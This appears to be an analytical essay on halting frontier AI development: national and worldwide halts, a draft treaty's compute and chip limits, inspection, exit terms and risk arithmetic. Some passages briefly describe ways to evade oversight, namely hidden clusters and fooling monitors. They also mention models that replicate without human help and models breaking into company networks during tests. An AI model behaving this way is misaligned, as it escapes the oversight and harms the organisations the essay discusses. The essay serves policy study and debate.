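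Models already running could still cause harm under a training halt, and so could stolen or openly published weights. The government would need separate powers to stop their use. It might also exempt its own military and intelligence projects, so the public could believe that all frontier training had ended when some of it was continuing in secret. Developers abroad would continue unless their governments stopped them too.

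If one country halted its AI industry, domestic developers could continue their work abroad. A company could rent a foreign data centre and direct the training from home, or its researchers could resign and start again in another country. The first is easier to prevent, because a law can bind a company wherever its computers are. Stopping researchers from emigrating would be much harder to justify, and those who left would take much of what they knew with them.

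Developers who left the United States to avoid a halt would still need a huge number of chips. The United States can restrict exports of the most advanced ones, so it could make leaving slow and expensive. A country such as France or Britain has much less control over the supply. If it halted its own frontier industry, a developer could move to the United States, where there are already chips, investors and colleagues.

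## Halting frontier development worldwide

A worldwide halt, unlike a national one, would also stop foreign developers and prevent companies from moving abroad to continue their work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but other countries continued, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

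In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a worldwide halt in the form of a draft treaty, borrowing from agreements on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and warships. They want to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They describe their numbers as guesses and admit that governments are not yet willing to sign. The draft is still worth examining because it is specific enough for readers to see where it might fail.

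### Limits on training and chips

The draft would cap the computation used to train a model at 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report the training run in advance and let inspectors examine its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Anyone could train freely below 10²² FLOP.

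A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Otherwise, a company could keep improving its best model through reinforcement learning without training a new one.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues want a wide margin because training methods improve, so a model trained at the limit in a few years could be much more capable than one trained at it today. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training.

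To enforce a training limit, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Under the draft, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would own enough to be affected. The reason for choosing 16 comes from a simple formula:

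time to reach a limit = limit in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

An H100 in efficient use performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which gives these times:

| Chips (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days |
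| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years |

Someone with 16 undeclared chips would have to run them continuously for two years to exceed the main limit. The operator of a very large data centre could exceed it in an afternoon, so inspectors would have to watch such centres all the time.

Countries would have 120 days to find and declare their larger clusters. Owners could keep their chips. Big data centres could stay where they were, but the owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a shared facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

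Chips are the chosen control point because they are much easier to find and count than the other things a developer needs. The weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, according to Barnett, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. The chips for frontier training need a large building and a lot of electricity. One H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, and a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city.

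Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines that TSMC needs, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Chips already sold would be harder to track. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, where inspectors could not use sales records to find them.

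### What would keep running and what research would stop

People could go on using today's chatbots. Under the draft, owners of declared chips could run existing models as long as inspectors could confirm that the chips weren't being used for forbidden training. Companies could also give those models modest further training within the limits. Work on narrower systems, such as self-driving cars and medical tools, could continue, and the treaty's technical body could let some of it exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep running open-weight models, but retraining them on a large scale would be illegal.

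"Today's chatbots" means whatever models exist when the agreement takes effect. A halt in November 2025 would have left the models of that year in use. A halt beginning in December 2026 would also leave GPT-6 Astra in use, unless governments made separate rules for it.

The draft restricts research as well as training, because better methods would let developers get more out of the same computing. The restrictions cover research on better ways to train general-purpose models, to spread training across scattered sites, and to design and make AI chips. Governments would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited part of this work. Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it didn't make AI more capable in general.

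To check on researchers, the United States and China would interview people who had worked in restricted fields, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred are critical. Governments could plausibly track that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a few of them working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers would be very hard to notice.

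Governments have restricted research before, though the precedents are uncomfortable. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech remains unsettled, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided it. A gentler precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. AI researchers who lost their jobs because of a halt might need a similar program.

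### Inspection and enforcement

An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under the council would run the inspections and could change the limits for 30 days in an emergency. After that, either council member could veto the change.

Any participating country could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. If the council approved, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year.

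The consensus rule is a weakness because it lets the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence operations and giving both governments everything the technical body learns. A refusal would also look suspicious, but that might not be enough to hold the agreement together, particularly if the site was a military base that the host had ordinary reasons to keep secret.

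If a country broke the rules, the others would normally start with diplomacy, trade restrictions and sanctions. If these failed, the draft would allow cyberattacks on the offending project, seizure of its chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. The attacking country would have to explain its purpose publicly, stop once the threat was gone and take no territory. Signatories could also use these measures against countries that had never signed. Scher and colleagues point to American and Israeli action against Iran's nuclear programme, including the airstrikes of June 2025.

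The draft has every participant promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, but it's much harder to believe that a nuclear-armed country would keep this promise while another country bombed its data centres. Between the United States and China, the agreement would therefore depend mostly on inspection and on each side's wish to keep it going.

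### How well inspectors could check

Barnett and colleagues, whose 2025 list of measures covers training, later training and inference (running a finished model), also grade each measure's technological readiness. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, "medium" that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" that even a working prototype is missing. This table groups some of the measures by the activity they would mainly restrict, with research added:

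| Activity | Measures | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Training new models | Limits on training compute | High |
| | Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Medium |
| Later training of existing models | Models that resist further training for dangerous abilities | Low |
| Running models | Access for selected users only; limits on releasing weights | High |
| | Protection of weights against theft | Medium |
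| | Models that work only on particular hardware | Low |
| Several of these, through control of chips | Tracking of chip shipments; inspection and monitoring of data centres | High |
| | Tracking and control built into the chips | Low |
| Research | Tracking of key researchers | High |
| | Defining and banning dangerous research; surveillance of research work | Medium |

Governments could therefore start a halt on training with tools that mostly exist, but their tools for controlling models that have already spread are much weaker. A grade of "high" also doesn't account for politics. For example, the American government might refuse to let a Chinese inspector into an American data centre, even though there is no technical obstacle.

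Inspectors would first have to find the chips. They could compare sales records with what owners declare, interview technicians and look for unusual electricity use. Satellites can find data centres with more than about 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could reliably find clusters of 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100.

Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run one. Inspectors could therefore replace the fast cables between chips with slow ones, which would prevent the chips from taking part in a large training run while still letting them answer users' questions. They could also require operators to declare each job, then rerun a sample of the jobs to see whether the results match. Cameras and measurements of power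 and heat would provide further evidence.

On-site inspectors would be necessary at first because remote monitoring isn't secure enough. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate by the Center for a New American Security that secure controls inside chips would take two to five years to develop. They hope that adding these controls to existing chips would take only one or two more years. Until then, if inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Progress seems slow, since in August 2026 Barnett was still calling for these mechanisms to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments.

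### When limits on training stop being enough

Limits on training are sufficient only if nobody has yet trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett uses this term for a model that can directly cause a catastrophe or substantially help to develop one that can, and for any model that someone could modify to do either.

A ban on training can't prevent harm from a dangerous model that already exists. The developer could delete the model but could not prove to other countries that no copy remained. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves many more during the run, and someone could have taken a copy before inspectors arrived.

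Governments would then have to control inference as well. They could monitor what people ask models to do and block dangerous uses, such as research on better AI. Or they could restrict chips to running models on an approved list. Both options are more intrusive than checking for large training runs and would have to cover much smaller clusters. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the weights of a leading open model. A cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored because it's too slow for serious training could therefore be big enough to run a dangerous model.

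In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. This judgement may already be out of date, since METR has found signs that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Nobody has precisely defined how much a model must help to develop dangerous ones for that help to count as "substantial", so it is unclear whether today's models qualify. A government negotiating a halt now would be wise to plan for some control of inference from the start.

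### How governments could lose the chance

Barnett identifies 15 developments that could make a halt harder or impossible, and grades each by how easily governments could reverse it. Five are almost impossible to reverse. Two of these are advances in knowledge, namely better training methods and entirely new approaches that need far less computing power. The other three are the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of models that can survive and spread without human help.

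Six more developments would be difficult to reverse. Chips could spread to too many places to track, chip factories could multiply, and developers could learn to train one large model across many small sites. Restrictions on research could fail, society could come to depend on ever better AI, and power could become divided among more countries. The last four are reversible. Operators might find ways to fool the monitoring, AI companies might gain too much political influence, and governments might refuse inspections or be unwilling to punish violations.

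Apart from monitors being fooled, the reversible problems are all political. This makes it risky to wait for enough public support for a halt. Leaders can change their minds about inspections in a month, perhaps after a disaster, but by then the methods for training a dangerous model on a few chips might be public knowledge.

Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies for any of these developments, and concludes that governments should act early. This reasoning alone could justify almost any restriction at any time, since the point of no return might always be close, but his recommendations are more limited. He wants governments to track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, encourage small buyers to rent computing over the internet instead of buying chips, and pay for better monitoring technology. These steps would help even a government that only wanted to enforce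 its export controls, and none of them stops anyone from training a model.

### Stages, duration and exit

Scher and colleagues sketch six stages by which the world could arrive at their agreement and eventually leave it.

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips.
2. They open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and give notice of large training runs.
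3. They negotiate limits and test the inspection methods, while other countries make commitments of their own.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on making superintelligence safe and on problems such as mass unemployment.
6. Countries apply the solutions and build superintelligence carefully.

The agreement has no end date, and the halt could last for decades. Governments might lift it after researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend, and had agreed on how to keep a superintelligence under control. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk, but doubt anyone can know in advance that five years will be enough.

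A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice. During that time it would hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still face military action if it tried to build superintelligence. The United States would have to dismantle one of its most valuable industries to withdraw, so the right to do so is mostly nominal.

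In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends a much easier exit. Limits on training compute would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions under which governments could safely raise them. If the signatories couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests.

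The four-month figure is based on how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that suddenly obtains enough chips to compete and starts to build. The signatories would then need to withdraw in time to stay ahead. He assumes they have no dependable way to stop such a country, whereas Scher and colleagues assume they do, by force if necessary. This explains most of the difference between the two exit rules, and Finke says he would not recommend a withdrawal clause if no outside country could catch up.

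Deciding when AI has become safe enough is the hardest part of either plan. Finke compares possible conditions for ending the halt by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily others can verify them, how much freedom they leave each country, and whether past treaties have used them. A fixed date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it indicates little about safety. Progress in safety research and in society's preparations is the most accurate condition, but it has little precedent. A period without AI accidents is an unreliable condition, because safe use of limited models doesn't show that stronger ones would be safe, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an accident on purpose.

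A treaty that relaxes its limits once a model passes a safety test could relax them too early, because a defence can pass a test and fail soon afterwards. In one case, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. After the challenge opened to the public, several people did so within five days.

Past treaties offer little guidance on when to end a halt. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified when its goal would be achieved and the restrictions could end. Their exit terms deal mainly with countries that want to leave early. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003, and the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002.

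### Objections

A government could sign the agreement and still train a dangerous model in a hidden data centre. Inspectors would probably find a large one because of its power supply and the many people needed to build and run it. The draft agreement also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A cluster of 1,000 chips might escape notice, and it could exceed the main training limit in 12 days. But that limit is deliberately low, and a training run 100 times larger would take the same cluster more than three years, during which the project would have to stay secret and its chips would be getting old.

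Countries that refused to sign would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. Scher and colleagues expect that American and Chinese pressure would persuade nearly all of them to join. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status could keep it from signing. It already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the non-proliferation treaty, and a similar arrangement could work here. This reply is least convincing on military sites, because although Soviet and American officials inspected each other's nuclear sites during a period of deep distrust, they were counting missiles, which are easier to recognise than a forbidden calculation.

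**Better algorithms.** If the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will fit under the 10²⁴ limit after ln 100 ÷ ln *g* years. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3, which gives about four years. Barnett cites estimates as high as 60, which would give about one year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about 7.

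The research restrictions are meant to prevent this, and if they failed, the technical body could lower the limits. It would learn about new methods partly by testing the medium-sized models that developers could still train. But lower limits would require inspectors to monitor smaller clusters. After two years of progress at a factor of 3 per year, they would have to watch pairs of chips to get the protection the 16-chip rule gives now. At some point they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable and possibly unworkable. The halt can therefore last for decades only if the research restrictions mostly succeed, and they are the hardest part of the plan to verify.

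**A burst of progress when the halt ends.** As in a national halt, developers could stockpile data, ideas and chips, then train enormous models as soon as it was legal. Finke acknowledges that a fixed end date would encourage this, and proposes raising the limit in steps so that governments could see what the new models can do before allowing larger ones. The draft by Scher and colleagues also lets the council cap the number of chips made each year, so that fewer would be available when the halt ends. These measures would probably make the burst smaller, but they would work less well if the agreement collapsed suddenly, since no one would be enforcing the steps.

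**Lost benefits.** A worldwide halt would delay the same benefits as a national halt, but in every country and perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues concede this, and also that investors would lose money and America would lose its technological lead. They reply that existing systems would keep running, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable in any other field.

The case for a long halt depends heavily on whether 10% is a reasonable estimate of the risk. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at everything, so most gave a lower number. Someone who believes the risk is one in a thousand could reasonably prefer a shorter halt or none, although a one-in-a-thousand chance of everyone dying is still a large risk.

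**Intrusive surveillance.** OpenAI once made this objection. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control.

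The two statements are compatible, because the first is about stopping everyone and the second is about what OpenAI would want. But a company willing to give up superintelligence to keep people in control has a strong reason to want its rivals stopped too, and stopping them would require the surveillance that its leaders doubted in 2023.

How much surveillance a halt needs depends on when it starts. For now, inspectors could concentrate on data centres and ignore personal laptops. Several thousand researchers would lose a good deal of privacy, and their governments would have to prevent the interviews and employment checks from spreading to people unconnected to the work. If dangerous models become small enough to train or run on ordinary computers, the 2023 description will be much more accurate.

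The draft concentrates power by giving two governments control of the world's most advanced computing. Other countries could propose changes and attend reviews, but they would have no vote on amendments and could face attack if they disobeyed. A government could also abuse its new powers over researchers at home. Scher and colleagues answer that without a halt, superintelligence might give one to ten people at a private company unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards.

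The comparison is persuasive for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. For anyone who doesn't, the agreement would definitely concentrate power in order to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. Adding other countries to the council would help, though the consensus rule would give each new member a veto and slow decisions.

### Talks between the United States and China

Every plan for a worldwide halt depends on the United States and China, which have only begun to talk about AI. In 2024 they agreed to limit AI's control over nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express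 Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

Those announcements don't limit what either country may train. The publicly known talks in December 2026 belong to the first two stages that Scher and colleagues describe. They include a line of communication, but neither the exchange of confidential reports nor notice of training runs. A channel for incidents could still matter a great deal. If an American model broke into a Chinese network during a test, as models broke into several companies in 2026, officials could use the channel to explain that it was not a deliberate attack.

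Trump's promise not to put "brakes" on AI makes an early agreement unlikely. But the governments could exchange the locations of large data centres, as Barnett recommends, without agreeing to slow down. That would give inspectors a starting point if leaders later changed their minds.

### The dangers that end and remain

A worldwide halt on frontier training would greatly reduce the danger from new models, whether they came from the original developer, a domestic rival or a foreign one. It would also relieve the pressure to cut corners, because each developer could have some confidence that the others had stopped too. Secret projects would remain possible.

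New faults could still appear on a smaller scale. Developers could train modest models and give current ones up to 10²³ FLOP of further training, which might introduce bad behaviour or strengthen an existing fault. Inspectors would see the larger training runs but might not recognise the problem.

Models already in use could still cause harm after development halts, and so could stolen or published weights. The United States and China could begin a halt on training with the help of the few companies that make advanced chips, but they would then need the cooperation of every country with a large data centre. A halt on running a dangerous model could require the cooperation of everyone who has a copy and a few suitable chips.

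## How much danger and time each level accounts for

The table below sets the five levels against the seven dangers. Under the table's assumptions, a halt at either of the first two levels stops the models in question from running, and a halt at the other three stops training but leaves existing models in use.

| Danger | One model | Lineage | One training program | One country's industry | Worldwide |
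|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by a model now running | Ended | Ended | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| The same model in other hands | Ended if no copy has left the developer's control; otherwise untouched | Ended if no copy or derived model has left; otherwise untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Successors that inherit its fault | Untouched | Ended | Ended | Ended | Reduced |
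| Fresh faults from the same developer | Untouched | Untouched | Ended | Ended | Reduced |
| New models from domestic rivals | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Ended | Reduced |
| Models from abroad or secret projects | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced |
| Pressure to cut corners | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced | Reduced |
| **Who must act** | The developer and partners that run the model; everyone with a copy, if copies are out | The same, plus customers with fine-tuned versions | The developer's managers | The national government, or all the developers together | The United States and China, then every country with a large data centre |

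In the last three columns, "ended" and "reduced" apply only while the halt lasts. A worldwide halt reduces some dangers that a national halt ends, because the draft treaty would still allow small training runs.

Every danger gets the same space in the table, though some are probably much more likely than others to end in catastrophe. How much a halt achieves also depends on how the risk is divided among developers.

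### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that eight developers work at the frontier, five in one country and three abroad. Call each one's chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year *h*, so that it gets through the year safely with a probability of 1 − *h*. If the risks are independent, multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all eight get through:

total yearly risk = 1 − (1 − *h₁*) × (1 − *h₂*) × … × (1 − *h₈*)

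Nobody knows the real values of *h*. The table uses two invented sets with almost the same total. In the first, every developer has a 2% risk. In the second, the leader has a 10% risk, the other seven have 0.7% each, and any halt includes the leader.

| What stops | Risk left if all eight have 2% | Risk left if the leader has 10% and the rest 0.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.9% | 14.3% |
| A model carrying a quarter of its developer's risk | 14.5% | 11.9% |
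| A lineage carrying half of it | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| One developer | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| Five domestic developers | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| All eight | 0% | 0% |

The last three rows assume that a halted developer also switches off its existing models, which goes further than halting training.

When the risk is spread evenly across companies, one company can reduce it very little, even by shutting down completely. When most of the risk comes from the leading company, the total falls by two-thirds if that company stops, and withdrawing just one of its models reduces risk more than closing a whole company does in the even case. But if one of the other seven companies stopped instead, the remaining risk would be 13.7%.

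Which case is closer to reality depends on the source of the danger. If only the most capable model could cause a catastrophe, most of the risk would come from the company that has it. If the danger came mainly from carelessness or from training methods the whole industry uses, the risk would be spread more evenly across companies. The break-ins of 2026 look closer to an even spread, since they involved models from four companies, but the risk of something much worse might be distributed differently.

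The formula also assumes that developers' failures are independent. Suppose instead that all eight use the same training method, and that there is a 2% chance this year that the method leads to a catastrophe wherever anyone uses it. The total risk is then only 2%, but halting seven of the eight developers doesn't lower it, because the eighth still uses the method.

Real risks probably come from a mixture of shared and separate causes. If each kind of cause gave every developer a 1% risk, the total risk would be 8.6%, and halting the five domestic developers would reduce it to 3.9%.

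Rivals could also cancel the benefit of a halt by taking more risks. In the even case, one developer's halt achieves nothing if the other seven each raise their risk from 2% to about 2.3%, and a company might easily do that while hurrying to win the absent competitor's customers. The three foreign developers would each have to raise their risk from 2% to 5.2% to cancel a halt by all five domestic ones.

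In the uneven case, the seven followers would each have to triple their risk, from 0.7% to 2.2%, to cancel the effect of the leader's halt. But most of the danger would also return if just one of them, without becoming any more reckless, reached the point where the leader stopped and took on the same 10% risk. The total would then rise to 13.7%.

### How long a halt delays the frontier

Suppose that the leader is three months ahead and stops for a year, while everyone else keeps to their usual pace. For three months, the best model in the world gets no better. Then the nearest rival passes it, and by the end of the year the former leader is nine months behind. The year-long halt has delayed the frontier by three months. As a rule:

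delay = the length of the halt, or the gap to the next developer still working, whichever is shorter

In the uneven example, if the gap is three months, the leader's halt leaves a risk of 11.6% for the year instead of 4.8%, because a rival spends the other nine months where the leader would have been. If the gap is nine months, the remaining risk is 7.1%.

Halting a model or a lineage gains almost no time by this measure, because its developer keeps working. Halting one American company's whole program gains at most that company's lead over the next one. Those leads are often only a few months, so Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

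The leads can be even shorter. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, run by the research group Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record on March 31, 2025, and OpenAI's o3 passed it 16 days later.

In late 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released leading models within about three weeks. In Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, GPT-5.2 152.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 149.9. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the four points between first and third equal roughly three and a half months of progress. The margins of error for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 overlap enough that either could have been ahead.

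### The American lead over China

If the whole American industry stopped, the next developer would probably be Chinese. Estimates made in 2026 put Chinese developers anywhere from a couple of weeks to a year behind American ones. Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

The disagreement is partly about which tests to trust. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it admitted it was about three to six months behind the frontier, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests on V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek has an obvious interest in reporting a small gap, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

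The measurements differ even on whether the gap is growing. CAISI found it was growing, an index by the company Artificial Analysis showed it roughly constant, and Britain's AI Security Institute found it was shrinking. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

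In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the eight-month cushion "may have collapsed". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

That was probably too strong. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself published, but it beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months later, and at the end of November Amodei still put the usual gap at six to 12 months.

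Release dates can also make the American lead look smaller than it is. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 came out about two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and scored slightly higher on the Artificial Analysis index. But Anthropic already had Mythos in February, when it released Opus 4.6. The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* counts that unreleased model and estimates a gap of about six months. Unreleased models are the ones to compare when considering a halt on training, because a company that stops training still has them.

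The rule about delay also assumes that followers keep their usual pace when the leader stops, but Chinese developers might slow down. The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because it relies on American models and methods. In *America First*, mtslive applies the same reasoning to open models from the rest of the world. thezvi doubts China would push the frontier much further even after catching up.

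Theft could shrink American companies' lead over China to almost nothing. The AI Futures Project considers the companies' security far too weak to keep out a determined government, so China might get their best models soon after they build them. A halt during which the companies improved their security could therefore leave them with a larger lead than racing would.

In the uneven example, a year-long halt by all five domestic developers leaves a risk of 6.0%, instead of the 2.1% in the table, if one foreign developer reaches the leader's old position after seven months and takes on the leader's 10% risk. The national halt still removes more than half of the danger, but most of the rest comes in the last five months.

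### The gap to open-weight models

If a government withdraws a closed model because of its capabilities, it has limited time before anyone can download a similar one. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. The average difference in score was eight points, which would take nearly seven months to gain at 14 points a year, so even one organisation's data can support quite different estimates of the lag.

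The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The results on private questions are probably a better guide to how long a withdrawal would be useful.

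An average can also hide large differences between skills. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, almost level with the best American models in mathematics but further behind in cybersecurity. A government that withdrew a model because of its hacking ability might therefore have longer than the average before open-weight models matched that ability.

### When the time is most useful

A worldwide halt leaves no other developer to continue the work, except in secret or in a country that stays out. The AI Futures Project thinks a domestic slowdown could gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades.

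An extra month may be worth more later than now. The AI Futures Project argues that the risk of going too fast will be highest once AI does most AI research, and that more capable models could by then help with safety work. A country that uses up its lead today might have none left by then. But a government that plans to slow down later may change its mind or recognise the right moment too late. An early slowdown would also give officials some practice.

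### When one party can spoil the result

The danger and time calculations differ in how much each developer's halt contributes. Economists have studied the same difference in public goods, which people can use without depleting them and cannot easily keep from others. The classic example is a lighthouse (Whiteside 2009, reviewing Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*). Safety from an AI catastrophe is also a public good, since a country that provided it could not keep the benefit to itself.

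In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that individual contributions to a public good can combine in different ways. If *x₁*, *x₂* and so on are the contributions, the amount everyone gets, *X*, might be:

- **their sum**, *X* = *x₁* + *x₂* + … + *xₙ*
- **the smallest** (weakest link), *X* = min(*x₁*, *x₂*, …, *xₙ*)
- **the largest** (best shot), *X* = max(*x₁*, *x₂*, …, *xₙ*)

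Barrett (2007), in a talk about *Why Cooperate?*, discussed three global problems. One country with a suitable rocket could deflect an asteroid and save everyone, so only the best effort counts. Slowing climate change depends on the sum of what countries do. Polio is a weakest-link problem because it isn't eradicated until every country is free of it.

A developer whose weights have not leaked can stop its own model more or less alone. In the even example, each developer that stops takes nearly two points off the total yearly risk, so the reductions roughly add up. The time gained depends mostly on the fastest developer still working, because that developer sets the pace of the frontier. Anthropic has written that a meaningful pause would need agreement among "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic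 Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

Free riding, which means benefiting while others do the work, should be least common with weakest-link goods. If every other country has eliminated polio, the last one decides whether the whole effort succeeds, so it can't leave the work to someone else. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, with players who contributed in turn. As the theory predicted, free riding was least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule.

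Real campaigns can be harder than the experiments. Eradicating smallpox brought benefits worth more than 400 times its cost, yet the campaign nearly failed. Some countries could not eliminate the disease without help, and the others were slow to pay for that help.

As with polio eradication, one country can spoil a worldwide AI halt for all the others, even unintentionally. A review of *Why Cooperate?* points out that failed states can be the weak links in a joint effort, which gives richer countries a reason to help them. In an AI halt, the weak link could be a government unable to inspect its own data centres, and the United States and China would then have good reason to pay for its inspectors.

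An AI halt is easier than polio eradication in one respect. Any country where polio survives can prevent eradication, but only countries with a large supply of advanced chips can push the AI frontier forward. Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. A halt therefore needs only a few countries to take part for now, though it would need more if training came to require fewer chips.

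If only the United States and China stopped, they might still gain a couple of years. Economists would call such a halt a "weaker-link" good, because the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still count. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that countries can sometimes design arrangements for such goods that make everyone better off and that each country has its own reasons to keep.

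Polio is a poor comparison for an AI halt because countries' motives differ. A country that kept developing AI while the others stopped could gain a great deal of money and military power, whereas no country gains by keeping polio. Barrett gives a separate chapter to "mutual restraint", in which states agree on what they ought not to do. An AI halt is as much a case of mutual restraint as a weakest-link problem, so we can learn little from the encouraging experiments about whether the last country would join.

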